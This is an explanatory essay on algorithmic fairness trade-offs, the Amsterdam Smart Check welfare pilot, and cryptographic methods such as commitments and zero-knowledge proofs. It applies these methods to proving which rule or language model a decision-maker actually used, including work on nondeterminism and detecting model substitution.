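|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would not repay | 200 | 500 |
| Repayers approved | 720 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
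| Non-repayers approved | 80 (40%) | 50 (10%) |
| All approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |

The lender could truthfully claim two kinds of equality, but it approves 40 percent of the applicants in group A who would not repay and only 10 percent of those in group B. A refused applicant in group B might complain that people in group A who were also going to default were four times as likely to get a loan. But if a loan harms someone who cannot repay it, group A has the complaint instead.

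The lender did not cause this gap by carelessness. The four quantities are linked by arithmetic:

false approval rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The base rate, p, is the share of the group that would repay. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers whom the lender approves, and the false approval rate is the share of non-repayers whom it approves. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay.

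The formula comes from counting applicants. In a group of N applicants, pN would repay, and the lender approves TPR × pN of them. For each approved applicant who would repay, the lender approves (1 − PPV)/PPV who would default, which makes TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV in total. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N applicants in the group who would default gives the false approval rate. The rate is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4 for group A and 1 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1 for group B. The rates differ only because p/(1 − p), the odds that an applicant would repay, is 4 in group A and 1 in group B.

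The lender can equalise the false approval rates, but then it has to give up one of its other equalities:

| What the lender does | Repayers approved (A, B) | Approved applicants who repay (A, B) | Non-repayers approved (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 40%, 10% |
| Lends to 150 more non-repayers in B | 90%, 90% | 90%, 69% | 40%, 40% |
| Screens out 60 more non-repayers in A | 90%, 90% | 97%, 90% | 10%, 10% |
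| Keeps a random quarter of its approvals in A | 22.5%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% |

Few people would mind if the lender screened out more defaulters in group A, but that would require better information about them, which the lender would presumably already be using if it were available. Drawing lots needs no new information, but it would deny loans to 620 people in group A who would have repaid, up from 80 before.

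The lender also cannot equalize overall approval rates without giving something up. It now approves 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B. If it approved 800 people in group B, at least 300 would default, because only 500 people in the group would repay.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used an equivalent formula to explain the dispute over COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending. ProPublica had found that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as their white counterparts. The company replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both were right about the facts. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a score whose high-risk rating means the same chance of reoffending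 for both races will unavoidably have some inequality in error rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar result in 2016. They showed that a score cannot be calibrated and also have the same average in both groups for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders. Corbett-Davies and colleagues came to the same conclusion as Chouldechova at about the same time. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly.

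These results rule out some combinations of fairness measures, but not all. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a model can approve repayers at the same rate and have the same predictive value in both groups despite unequal base rates, as the lender's does. The false-approval rates then differ, and it advises practitioners to consider that gap before they aim for both equalities. A single cut-off will not usually produce even these two. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the groups have base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and a calibrated score has the same cut-off for everyone. The predictive values are fairly close, at 73.1 and 68.5 percent, but the false-positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent, and the model misses 28.2 percent of the real cases in the first group and 52.6 percent in the second.

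The formula also takes the base rates as given, although the lender may have influenced them. If the lender has charged group B higher interest, more people in that group will have defaulted. Before treating the conflict as fixed, the lender should ask whether it could narrow the difference in repayment rates, for example by offering smaller loans or longer terms.

### Choosing a measure and writing it down

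The lender still has to decide which equality to give up. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against treating equal false-positive rates (here, false approval rates) as a measure of fairness. One reason to distrust these rates is that they depend heavily on who applies. If 300 more people from group A applied with no hope of repaying, and the lender refused them all, the group's false approval rate would fall from 40 percent to 16 percent, even though the lender treated everyone else as before.

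That objection is not decisive, because the share of repayers approved has the same weakness. It would rise if 300 very safe borrowers applied. A better reason is that the two errors hurt people differently. A repayer who is refused loses a loan she could have afforded, while a non-repayer who is refused loses one that would have ended in default. On this view, a lender that equalises the approval of repayers is doing much the same thing as a court that equalises false positives, because both are protecting people who would have done what was asked of them.

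The lender should also set a minimum approval rate for repayers in each group. If it promises only a small gap between the groups, it can keep that promise by refusing more repayers in the group that does better. If the permitted gap is very small, a fair model could fail by chance. Even if the true approval rate for repayers were 90 percent in both groups, samples of 800 and 500 repayers would show a gap of more than 3.4 percentage points about one time in twenty.

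The lender also has to measure what it has promised. It never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't use its ordinary records to calculate what share of repayers it approved. It could make trial loans to a random sample of refused applicants and see who repays, but this costs money, and a small sample will not be enough. If the lender made trial loans to one in ten of the people it refused in group B, it would expect to find only about five repayers.

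A short record of the lender's choice might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning | "Fair" means that people who would repay have an equal chance of a loan. Refusing them is the most harmful mistake. |
| Candidates | Equal approval of repayers; equal repayment among approved applicants; equal approval of non-repayers; equal approval overall. |
| Conflict | Past repayment rates are 80% in group A and 50% in group B. No imperfect model can equalise repayers' approvals, non-repayers' approvals and repayment among approved applicants. |
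| Choice | Equal approval of repayers comes first, and equal repayment among approved applicants second. |
| Rejected | Equal approval of non-repayers: without better data, we would have to refuse many more repayers in group A or accept many more defaults in group B. Equal approval overall: we would have to refuse repayers in group A, lend to people in group B who will default, or both. |
| Measurement | Trial loans to refused applicants chosen at random, enough to keep the margin of error below three points. |
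| Threshold | The model fails if the gap exceeds five points or if we approve fewer than 85% of repayers in either group. Staff then review every refusal until we have corrected the model. |
| Review | In twelve months, or earlier if interest rates or the mix of applicants change markedly. |
| Decision | Date and names, entered before we test any model. |

Another lender could follow the same steps and reasonably put equal repayment first, for instance because its borrowers lose their homes when they default. An applicant who disagreed could challenge the reason the lender gave, which she couldn't do if it had only published a score.

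### Smart Check in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam went through most of these steps with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city's investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and in some cases visit their homes unannounced, yet they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people for investigation and identify faulty applications more accurately.

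The city took many precautions. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age, as well as stand-ins like postal codes. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a government list of algorithms, staff assessed the likely effects on privacy and human rights and were trained not to trust the model too much. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias so it could compare them with the model.

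In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the journalists compare several definitions of fairness, with figures for the city's original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
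| Share of the whole group whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not needing investigation whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By most of these measures the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because needless investigations harm people and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. It decided against equalising the share of flags that were mistaken, on the grounds that this measure concerned the efficiency of the predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

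These are respectable reasons, but a model can meet the city's standard and still flag applicants who made no mistake more often in one group than in the other. The figures imply that, by the city's own labels, about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch ones needed investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, it would have met the standard exactly. But among applicants who had made no mistake, it would have flagged about 37 percent of those who were not Dutch and 28 percent of those who were.

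The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants.

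The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. They gave less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had needed investigation and more to those in which Western applicants had, and did the reverse for cases that had needed no investigation. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. But, as expected from the arithmetic, the gap between the groups in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for.

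In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, against Dutch applicants and women. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers would have, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. This could explain the extra flags, but not why the bias changed direction.

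The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account of the pilot, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is better supported because they published the figures. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' data, so the journalists sent the city their tests and it returned the totals. They had to trust the city's calculations, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

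Both accounts may be right about bias. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. A rate 22 percent higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in six. If the model made more mistakes overall, the same 22 percent difference would be less likely to be due to chance, but a pilot of this size could easily show a worrying gap without settling whether it was real.

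In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not meet its condition of ruling out unintended discrimination with certainty. No pilot could have met that condition, but a numerical threshold with a minimum number of cases would have given the team a test it could pass or fail.

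### Whether the procedure worked

One can read the story as a success, because the city chose a measure, gave its reasons, tested the model on real cases and stopped when the results were bad. It spent roughly €535,000 and ran relatively few applicants through the model.

In March 2022, some twenty months earlier, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had told the city to stop. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but carried on. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, told the journalists that the city had used every tool recommended for responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". On this reading, the answer was already available in 2022,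 and the procedure delayed the city in reaching it.

The delay reading seems stronger on whether to build the system at all. The pilot tested accuracy and bias, so even a perfect result would not have resolved the complaint about proportionality, and the city would probably have gone ahead anyway. In the terms of the 2021 proposal, the city did careful verification after too little validation. Elected council members also learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said that questions such as what counts as justified profiling are "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

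But stopping in 2022 would also have had a drawback. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city promised a report on their biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The Participation Council had always said that the old process discriminated too. A procedure that can only approve or reject a new system won't address problems with the existing process, so step one should probably also include examining how people make the decision now and what else might improve it.

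### Whether tools change what developers build

Most developers have fewer resources than Amsterdam, which had consultants, data scientists and several years. For *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021), Morley, Kinsey and colleagues surveyed 54 AI practitioners and interviewed six. Of those surveyed, 91 percent called ethical design very important. But 28 percent wanted ethical design specifications and only 13 percent had used any, while 24 percent wanted codes of conduct, which are vaguer, and about 20 percent had used them. Only 6 percent had used an outside ethics audit. One interviewee said that people wanted to do the right thing but did not know what it was or how to do it, and several would have preferred enforceable standards. The sample was small and the interviewees all worked in Britain, so the percentages are only a rough guide to practice at the time.

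Practice has since become more organised. Deng and colleagues describe recent studies in which teams look for bias while they are still defining the problem, and others in which good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. They also cite earlier fieldwork in which teams had not properly recorded how they chose their metrics and later struggled to interpret their evaluations. This supports writing down why a metric was chosen and which options were rejected, even if no outsider reads the record.

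Expertise has not kept up with the supply of tools. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it. Some people tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. This may fail, since Smart Check never used nationality but still treated nationalities differently. Practitioners also complain that they have time for only a superficial check, and that most tools examine a model's outputs but give little help with earlier choices, such as what to predict.

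It is still unclear whether any of this improves the finished systems. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) cites a survey in which practitioners reported that ethics guidelines had almost no effect on their behaviour, and *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) notes a lack of empirically proven methods, but both rely on earlier research. Independent studies of systems already in use are also scarce, at least in government. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of its decisions, found few other such studies.

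Smart Check is useful evidence because outsiders could follow a tool's effect from the test data into real use. Reweighting changed the model the way the team wanted on the test data, but the improvement did not carry over to the pilot. Looking only at the test data would have made reweighting seem like a success. A better study would give the same procedure to some development teams but not others, then compare how their systems treat people a year after release.

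## Proving that the announced rule was the rule applied

A lender can choose its fairness measure carefully, publish its reasons, and then refuse an applicant because an employee dislikes her. Her rejection letter will look the same as if the lender had followed its rule. Kroll and colleagues want decision-makers to be able to prove that they applied the announced rule, even when they have good reason to keep its contents secret. Their four requirements are that the same rule is used for every decision, that it is fixed before the decision-maker knows whom it will affect, that anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the results, and that no interested party controls any random inputs.

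### Why disclosure and testing are not enough

If the lender published its source code, applicants would learn less than they might expect. Even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do by reading its code. For a machine-learning system, the code shows only how the system learns, while the rule comes from the data. If the system keeps learning, its rule may change while people are still studying the code. Publishing the code also does not show that the lender ran it on a particular application.

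Many American jurisdictions allow only certified voting software, but according to Kroll and colleagues, officials have often installed newer, uncertified versions to get a new function or a bug fix. Voters in those cases could not rely on the certificate, because it covered a different version from the one in use.

An outside auditor could instead test the system as a black box by submitting made-up applications and comparing the results. This needs no access to the code and can reveal that similar people get different answers. However, the auditor learns little about why the answers differ, and nothing certain about applications she has not tried. Forty yes-or-no facts about a person allow more than a trillion combinations, so she could easily miss a rule that penalises one combination of postal code, gender and month of birth. The lender may also recognise her applications and treat them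 differently. The lender's own logs cannot prove which rule was applied either, since they are ordinary files that someone can rewrite.

Testing also has a mathematical limit. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a given way. A developer can still prove that one particular program does, especially if she designed it with the proof in mind. Kroll and colleagues therefore want developers to build in accountability from the start.

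### Sealing the rule and proving the result

One tool is software verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. A lender might prove that its scoring program never uses the applicant's sex, which no number of test applications could establish. Airbus has used such methods for flight software. But verification shows only that a program matches its specification, and the lender could still run a different program.

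Cryptographic commitments help a lender prove that the rule it announced was the rule it applied. To make one, the lender puts a file through a public mathematical function, which produces a short code to publish and a key to keep. Anyone who later receives the file and the key can check that they match the code, and no one can feasibly find a different file and key that also match. Kroll and colleagues compare this to a sealed envelope, though the lender can copy the code freely and print it in a newspaper.

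The lender makes three commitments: A to its rule, B to the inputs in a particular case, and C to the outcome. These alone do not show that the rule produced the outcome, because the lender could commit to a fair rule, a genuine application and an arbitrary refusal. It therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the inputs in B gives the outcome in C. The proof reveals neither the rule nor the applicant's data.

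A verifier can check a calculation without seeing it or repeating it, partly because checking can take far less computation than calculating. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers (matrices) in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer, a verifier can pick 1,000 random numbers, multiply them by the second table and then by the first, and compare the result with the claimed answer multiplied by the same random numbers. That takes about three million multiplications. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime number p, a wrong answer passes with a probability of at most 1/p, and p can be enormous. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this check, and *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses it to test the matrix products inside language models.

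That verifier can still see the tables. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof, in which the prover writes every step of the calculation as an equation and commits to the intermediate values. The prover then answers random challenges about those hidden values, and would almost certainly fail if an equation were false.

The lender can use the same method to prove facts about a secret rule, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender were reversed.

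### One decision, from publication to court

Suppose a tax agency uses secret software to choose which returns to audit. If it follows Kroll and colleagues' approach, one taxpayer's case might go like this:

1. In January, before any returns arrive, the agency publishes commitment A to its software in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
2. In April, a taxpayer files her return. The agency commits to the return (B), runs the software, which selects her for an audit, and commits to that result (C).
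3. The agency publishes B, C and a zero-knowledge proof that links them to A. It gives her the keys to B and C, so she can confirm that they contain her real return and her real result.
4. She has someone check the proof. She also confirms that it refers to the commitment from January, and that other taxpayers' proofs refer to the same one.
5. She still suspects that the agency wrote the rule with her in mind, because she had criticised it in the press. She sues, and the court orders the agency to hand over the software and the key to A, under an order that keeps them from the public.
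6. An expert confirms that the software matches the commitment, reruns it on her return, and reads it for anything that might single her out.

At the fifth step, the agency might claim to have lost the key. The court would then know that something was wrong, but not what. It could assume that the sealed file would have hurt the agency's case, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. The zero-knowledge proof at least shows that the agency did not seal a meaningless file in January, because it could not have built a valid proof on one.

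The agency has to publish A before it sees any returns. If it waited until May, it could read her return first and write a rule to catch her. It must also publish only one commitment. If it sealed fifty rules in January, it could wait for the returns and then use whichever rule selected the people it wanted. A public register that accepts only one commitment per tax year would prevent this.

### Why the random seed must bind

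Some procedures need randomness. A tax agency may choose some audits at random so that no cheat can be sure of escaping, and a lottery can allocate something scarce among people with equal claims. But a program that draws new random numbers on each run gives different results, which conflicts with the requirement that decisions be reproducible. The program can instead use a fixed method to calculate all its "random" numbers from a single recorded number, called a seed, so that anyone who reruns it with the same seed gets the same result.

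Whoever picks the seed then controls the draw. Suppose a favoured entrant has a 1 percent chance in each draw, and the operator can secretly rerun the draw and publish only the result he likes. The entrant loses k independent draws in a row with probability 0.99^k, so wins at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^k. This probability is 1 percent for a single draw, 63 percent for 100 draws and 95 percent for 300, and a computer can run thousands in a few minutes.

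If an operator repeats a random draw until he gets the result he wants, nobody can detect this from the published result, because an honest draw could have produced it. Recording the seed does not help if he records the one from the run he chose. The procedure has to commit him in advance to a seed he cannot predict or replace.

Kroll and colleagues suggest combining numbers from several sources. In a simple version, the operator, a charity and a public ceremony each supply a number from 0 to 99, and the seed is the last two digits of the sum. If they supply 47, 30 and 81, the total is 158 and the seed is 58. The seed is random as long as at least one of the numbers is random and independent of the others, so an entrant needs to trust only one source. A real seed would have to be far longer, because the operator could try all hundred possibilities beforehand. If the operator chooses his number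 after seeing the 30 and the 81, he can produce any seed he wants, so he has to commit to his number first and open the commitment after the ceremony.

An operator who knows the seed can still cheat by rearranging the list of entrants, so he must commit to the order as well. He could also claim a technical fault when he dislikes the result. If the rules then allow a new draw, his friend's chance of winning rises from 1 percent to almost 2, so the rules for a failed draw also need to be fixed beforehand.

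No single source of randomness satisfies everyone. The US standards agency NIST publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because NIST once approved a random-number method in which the National Security Agency had very likely created a back door. Physical draws can be biased even without fraud. A 1969 lottery that picked American draftees by birthday favoured some months over others.

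Insiders are also a danger. An employee of the association that ran the Hot Lotto game in several American states installed software on the system that controlled the draw and used what he learned from it to buy winning tickets. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2015.

### Redesigning the visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. As they described it in 2017, the State Department sorted applicants into six regions by country of birth, put each region's applicants in random order, and took people from the top of each list. A formula in the law determined how many to take. Officials then checked whether the winners were eligible for a visa.

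Some applicants suspected that the government was picking its friends as winners. This suspicion could put winners in danger at home, where people might take a visa as evidence of secret work for the United States. The Department had no good way to disprove it. Its software apparently took random numbers from the operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. In the 2012 lottery, the Department first announced incorrect results because of programming errors.

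It could not simply publish the list of applicants, because many do not want anyone to know they applied. Publishing anonymous record numbers would not work either, since an official could wait for the draw and then assign a winning number to a friend.

Under the redesign, the Department would publish a commitment to its software well before the draw, and a commitment to the data in all the applications. It would also commit to a secret random number before applications opened. A public ceremony or independent organisations would supply further random numbers, and applicants could add their own by typing a PIN on the form. These numbers would together form the seed for the draw. Afterwards, the Department would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed applications with that seed, gave the announced results. An auditor would check separately that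 the software follows the formula in the law.

An unsuccessful applicant could then confirm that she had lost a fair draw, without seeing anyone else's application. A winner could show suspicious neighbours that the Department had not hand-picked her.

The weak point is the list of entrants. An official could add invented people and, if one of them won, give the visa to someone he favoured. If each entry has a 1 percent chance of winning, 300 invented entrants would help him about as much as 300 secret draws. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving a list contains no extra names is difficult, and point to research on secure electronic voting for methods.

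### What proofs cost now

Kroll and colleagues warned that their methods could be inefficient for some applications, and large neural networks are the clearest case. A proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) for a seven-billion-parameter model requires allocating about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on one graphics processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

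The figures below come from their review, except for the last row, which comes from *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025). The comparison is rough because the systems differ in hardware, security level and settings.

| What the proof shows | Parameters in the model | Reported time or speed |
|---|---|---|
| The model processed a 2,048-token text correctly | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| The model generated a whole text | 124 million; 270 million | 174 tokens a minute; 86 tokens a minute |
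| The model generated a text (the company Attestable's system) | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |
| One fine-tuning step followed the declared method | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| A trained model reaches its claimed score on inputs that an auditor chose | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds |
| Training added the promised privacy protection | up to 11.2 million | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example |
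| A model meets a fairness measure | 47 million | 343 seconds |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) Checking a proof is much faster, usually taking a few seconds or less.

Progress has been quick. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. That estimate multiplied the time for one pass through the model by the number of tokens, whereas newer systems can prove a whole answer together. Attestable's figure, if it carries over to everyday use, would remove most of the objection about overhead. As recently as September 2026, however, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers, and it judged the overhead far too high to be commercially viable.

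Within any one system, proofs still take much longer for larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a run of GPT-2, an old language model, on only 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the small version and 526 seconds for the large one.

Proving a whole training run is harder than proving an answer. At the speeds in the table, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours to prove, about a thousand times longer than the training itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by checking the finished model on an auditor's inputs, so the amount of computation does not depend on the number of training steps. Its reported times are sums of separate measurements for each kind of operation. This sort of proof would show a regulator how well a model performs, but not whether the company trained it on forbidden data.

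The fairness proof has a similar limitation. To save time, Zhang and Dong measure fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without using a specific dataset. If a lender had promised two groups the same approval rate among applicants who would repay, it would need a proof about the people who actually applied.

Another way to save money is to prove only a sample of the calculation. Lim and Yong split a model's work into parts, have the provider commit to the values passed between parts, and then choose at random which parts it must prove. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving all 47 parts took 1,256 seconds, and proving seven took 277. For a model with 70 billion parameters, proving five of its 163 parts took 1,259 seconds. Two of those five were always the parts that touch the question and the answer. The other three were drawn at random from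 the remaining 161, so a single falsified part among those 161 had a 3 in 161 chance of being caught, or about 1.9 percent.

The choice of sample needs the same protection as a lottery seed. If the provider's own commitments determine the sample, the provider can falsify a value, see which parts it would have to prove, and try again until the sample misses the false parts. In a test with GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore want someone else to supply the random challenge that determines the sample, after the provider has registered a single set of commitments.

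Some faster methods give up part of the guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a full cryptographic proof of an answer from a seven-billion-parameter model. Its own method commits to the calculation in under six milliseconds, but relies on an assumption about how easily different models' internal values can be told apart.

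Scoring a loan or running a visa draw takes far less computation than running any of these language models. The computation needed to prove which rule was applied is therefore a weaker excuse for not doing so when a bank uses a simple scoring formula than when a company lets a chatbot make its decisions.

### When identical requests get different answers

Suppose a housing agency asks a language model whether each applicant qualifies for a flat. Its staff might expect the same application to get the same answer every time, at least at "temperature 0", a setting that makes the model always pick the most probable next token.

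In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested whether a large open model would repeat its answer by sending it the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

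The cause is rounding. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A server handles several people's requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds. The same application can therefore get a different result depending on how busy the server is.

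Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order no longer depends on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on this work for SGLang, a program for running language models.

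Outputs can also vary because servers save time by storing and reusing intermediate results for text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect on tasks in which a model uses software tools over several turns, with one request at a time and a fixed seed. Repeated runs matched in every token when the server did not reuse stored results. With reuse, one seven-billion-parameter model took a different course in 37.4 percent of tasks, and in 82.5 percent when its numbers were compressed to four bits. In a separate set of mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. A test of average accuracy would therefore have missed these changes, even though they could matter to individual applicants.

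When the stored results were back in the same state, the server produced exactly the same output. It was following a fixed rule, but one of the inputs was missing from the request. Kroll and colleagues require a reproducible system to record everything from its environment that affects the result. For a language model, that means recording at least the exact model, any hidden instructions, the settings, the seed and the state of the server. The server's state can be left out if a deterministic mode keeps it from affecting the result.

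The variation probably matters most for people with borderline applications. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it has little effect on tokens to which a model gives a probability close to 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An applicant who clearly qualifies should therefore get the same answer on a busy day as on a quiet one, but the answer may change for an applicant if the model gives approval and denial similar probabilities.

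Many services also use a higher temperature, which makes the model choose among likely tokens at random. A member of staff can then rerun an application until the model approves it, as the lottery operator did. If the model approves an application one time in ten, the probability of getting an approval within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The agency should fix the random seed for each application in advance, or at least record every attempt.

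### When the model changes without notice

An agency that rents a model over the internet also depends on the provider to keep supplying the same one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution, in which a provider secretly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. A provider may do this to save money, or may update the model without telling the agency. Either way, two people who apply a week apart may be judged by different rules.

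In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from ten providers. Every hour they sent each service the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, and none among OpenAI's 19 services. Almost all the changes affected models whose parameters are public, where users might expect more stability.

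The method costs about 14 cents a year for each service, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the researchers asked for an explanation, two providers said they could not share details and two others did not reply. Only about a quarter of the services the researchers could reach through one large marketplace supplied the probabilities.

Substitution seems to be a bigger problem among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested 24 models sold by three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a "fingerprint" test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a medical exam, the official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent, while the resellers' versions scored about 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues caution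 that a failed fingerprint test supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it, or show that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

A provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that uses only the text of the answers. The auditor runs her own copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. She adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, and counts the answers that still look too unlikely.

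With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a cheaper model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model on the developer's own platform, the test never detected it. The auditor also needs her own copy of the model, so she can't use the method on models that companies keep private.

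For private models, Song (2026) proposes a remedy in *FlashProve-Next* that closely follows Kroll and colleagues' scheme. The provider publishes one commitment to the model's parameters, number formats, hidden instructions and method of choosing tokens. It answers requests as usual, then proves that it correctly carried out a random sample of the calculations behind each answer. A customer could check that all her answers refer to the same commitment.

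At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass the check. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model for the whole answer, would exceed that limit. Lowering the limit to 10 percent would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and roughly 6.6 times as much proving. The largest complete test so far used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which seems small beside the models that companies sell, and the proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

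Most other systems produce proofs for a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, and this version may not behave like the original. Lim and Yong found that their simplified version chose the same next token as the original only about 85 percent of the time. If the housing agency decided applications with the original model but published proofs for the simplified one, the proofs would be for a rule it had not applied. The agency could avoid this by checking that the simplified version works well enough and then using that version to make its decisions.

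### False inputs and secret rules

A valid proof does not show that the rule is good, as the Dutch benefits affair illustrates. A commitment also binds a company only to a particular file. Lim and Yong point out that if a provider commits to a weak model and advertises it under a famous name, someone else has to check that the model is the one advertised.

The inputs may be false too. If a bank records an applicant's income as €20,000 when she earns €30,000, it can still prove that its rule refuses people with her recorded income. If the bank gives her the key to her own inputs, she can find the mistake. She is less able to correct a credit agency's score, because she doesn't know what it should be. The agency would therefore need to publish its own commitments and proofs.

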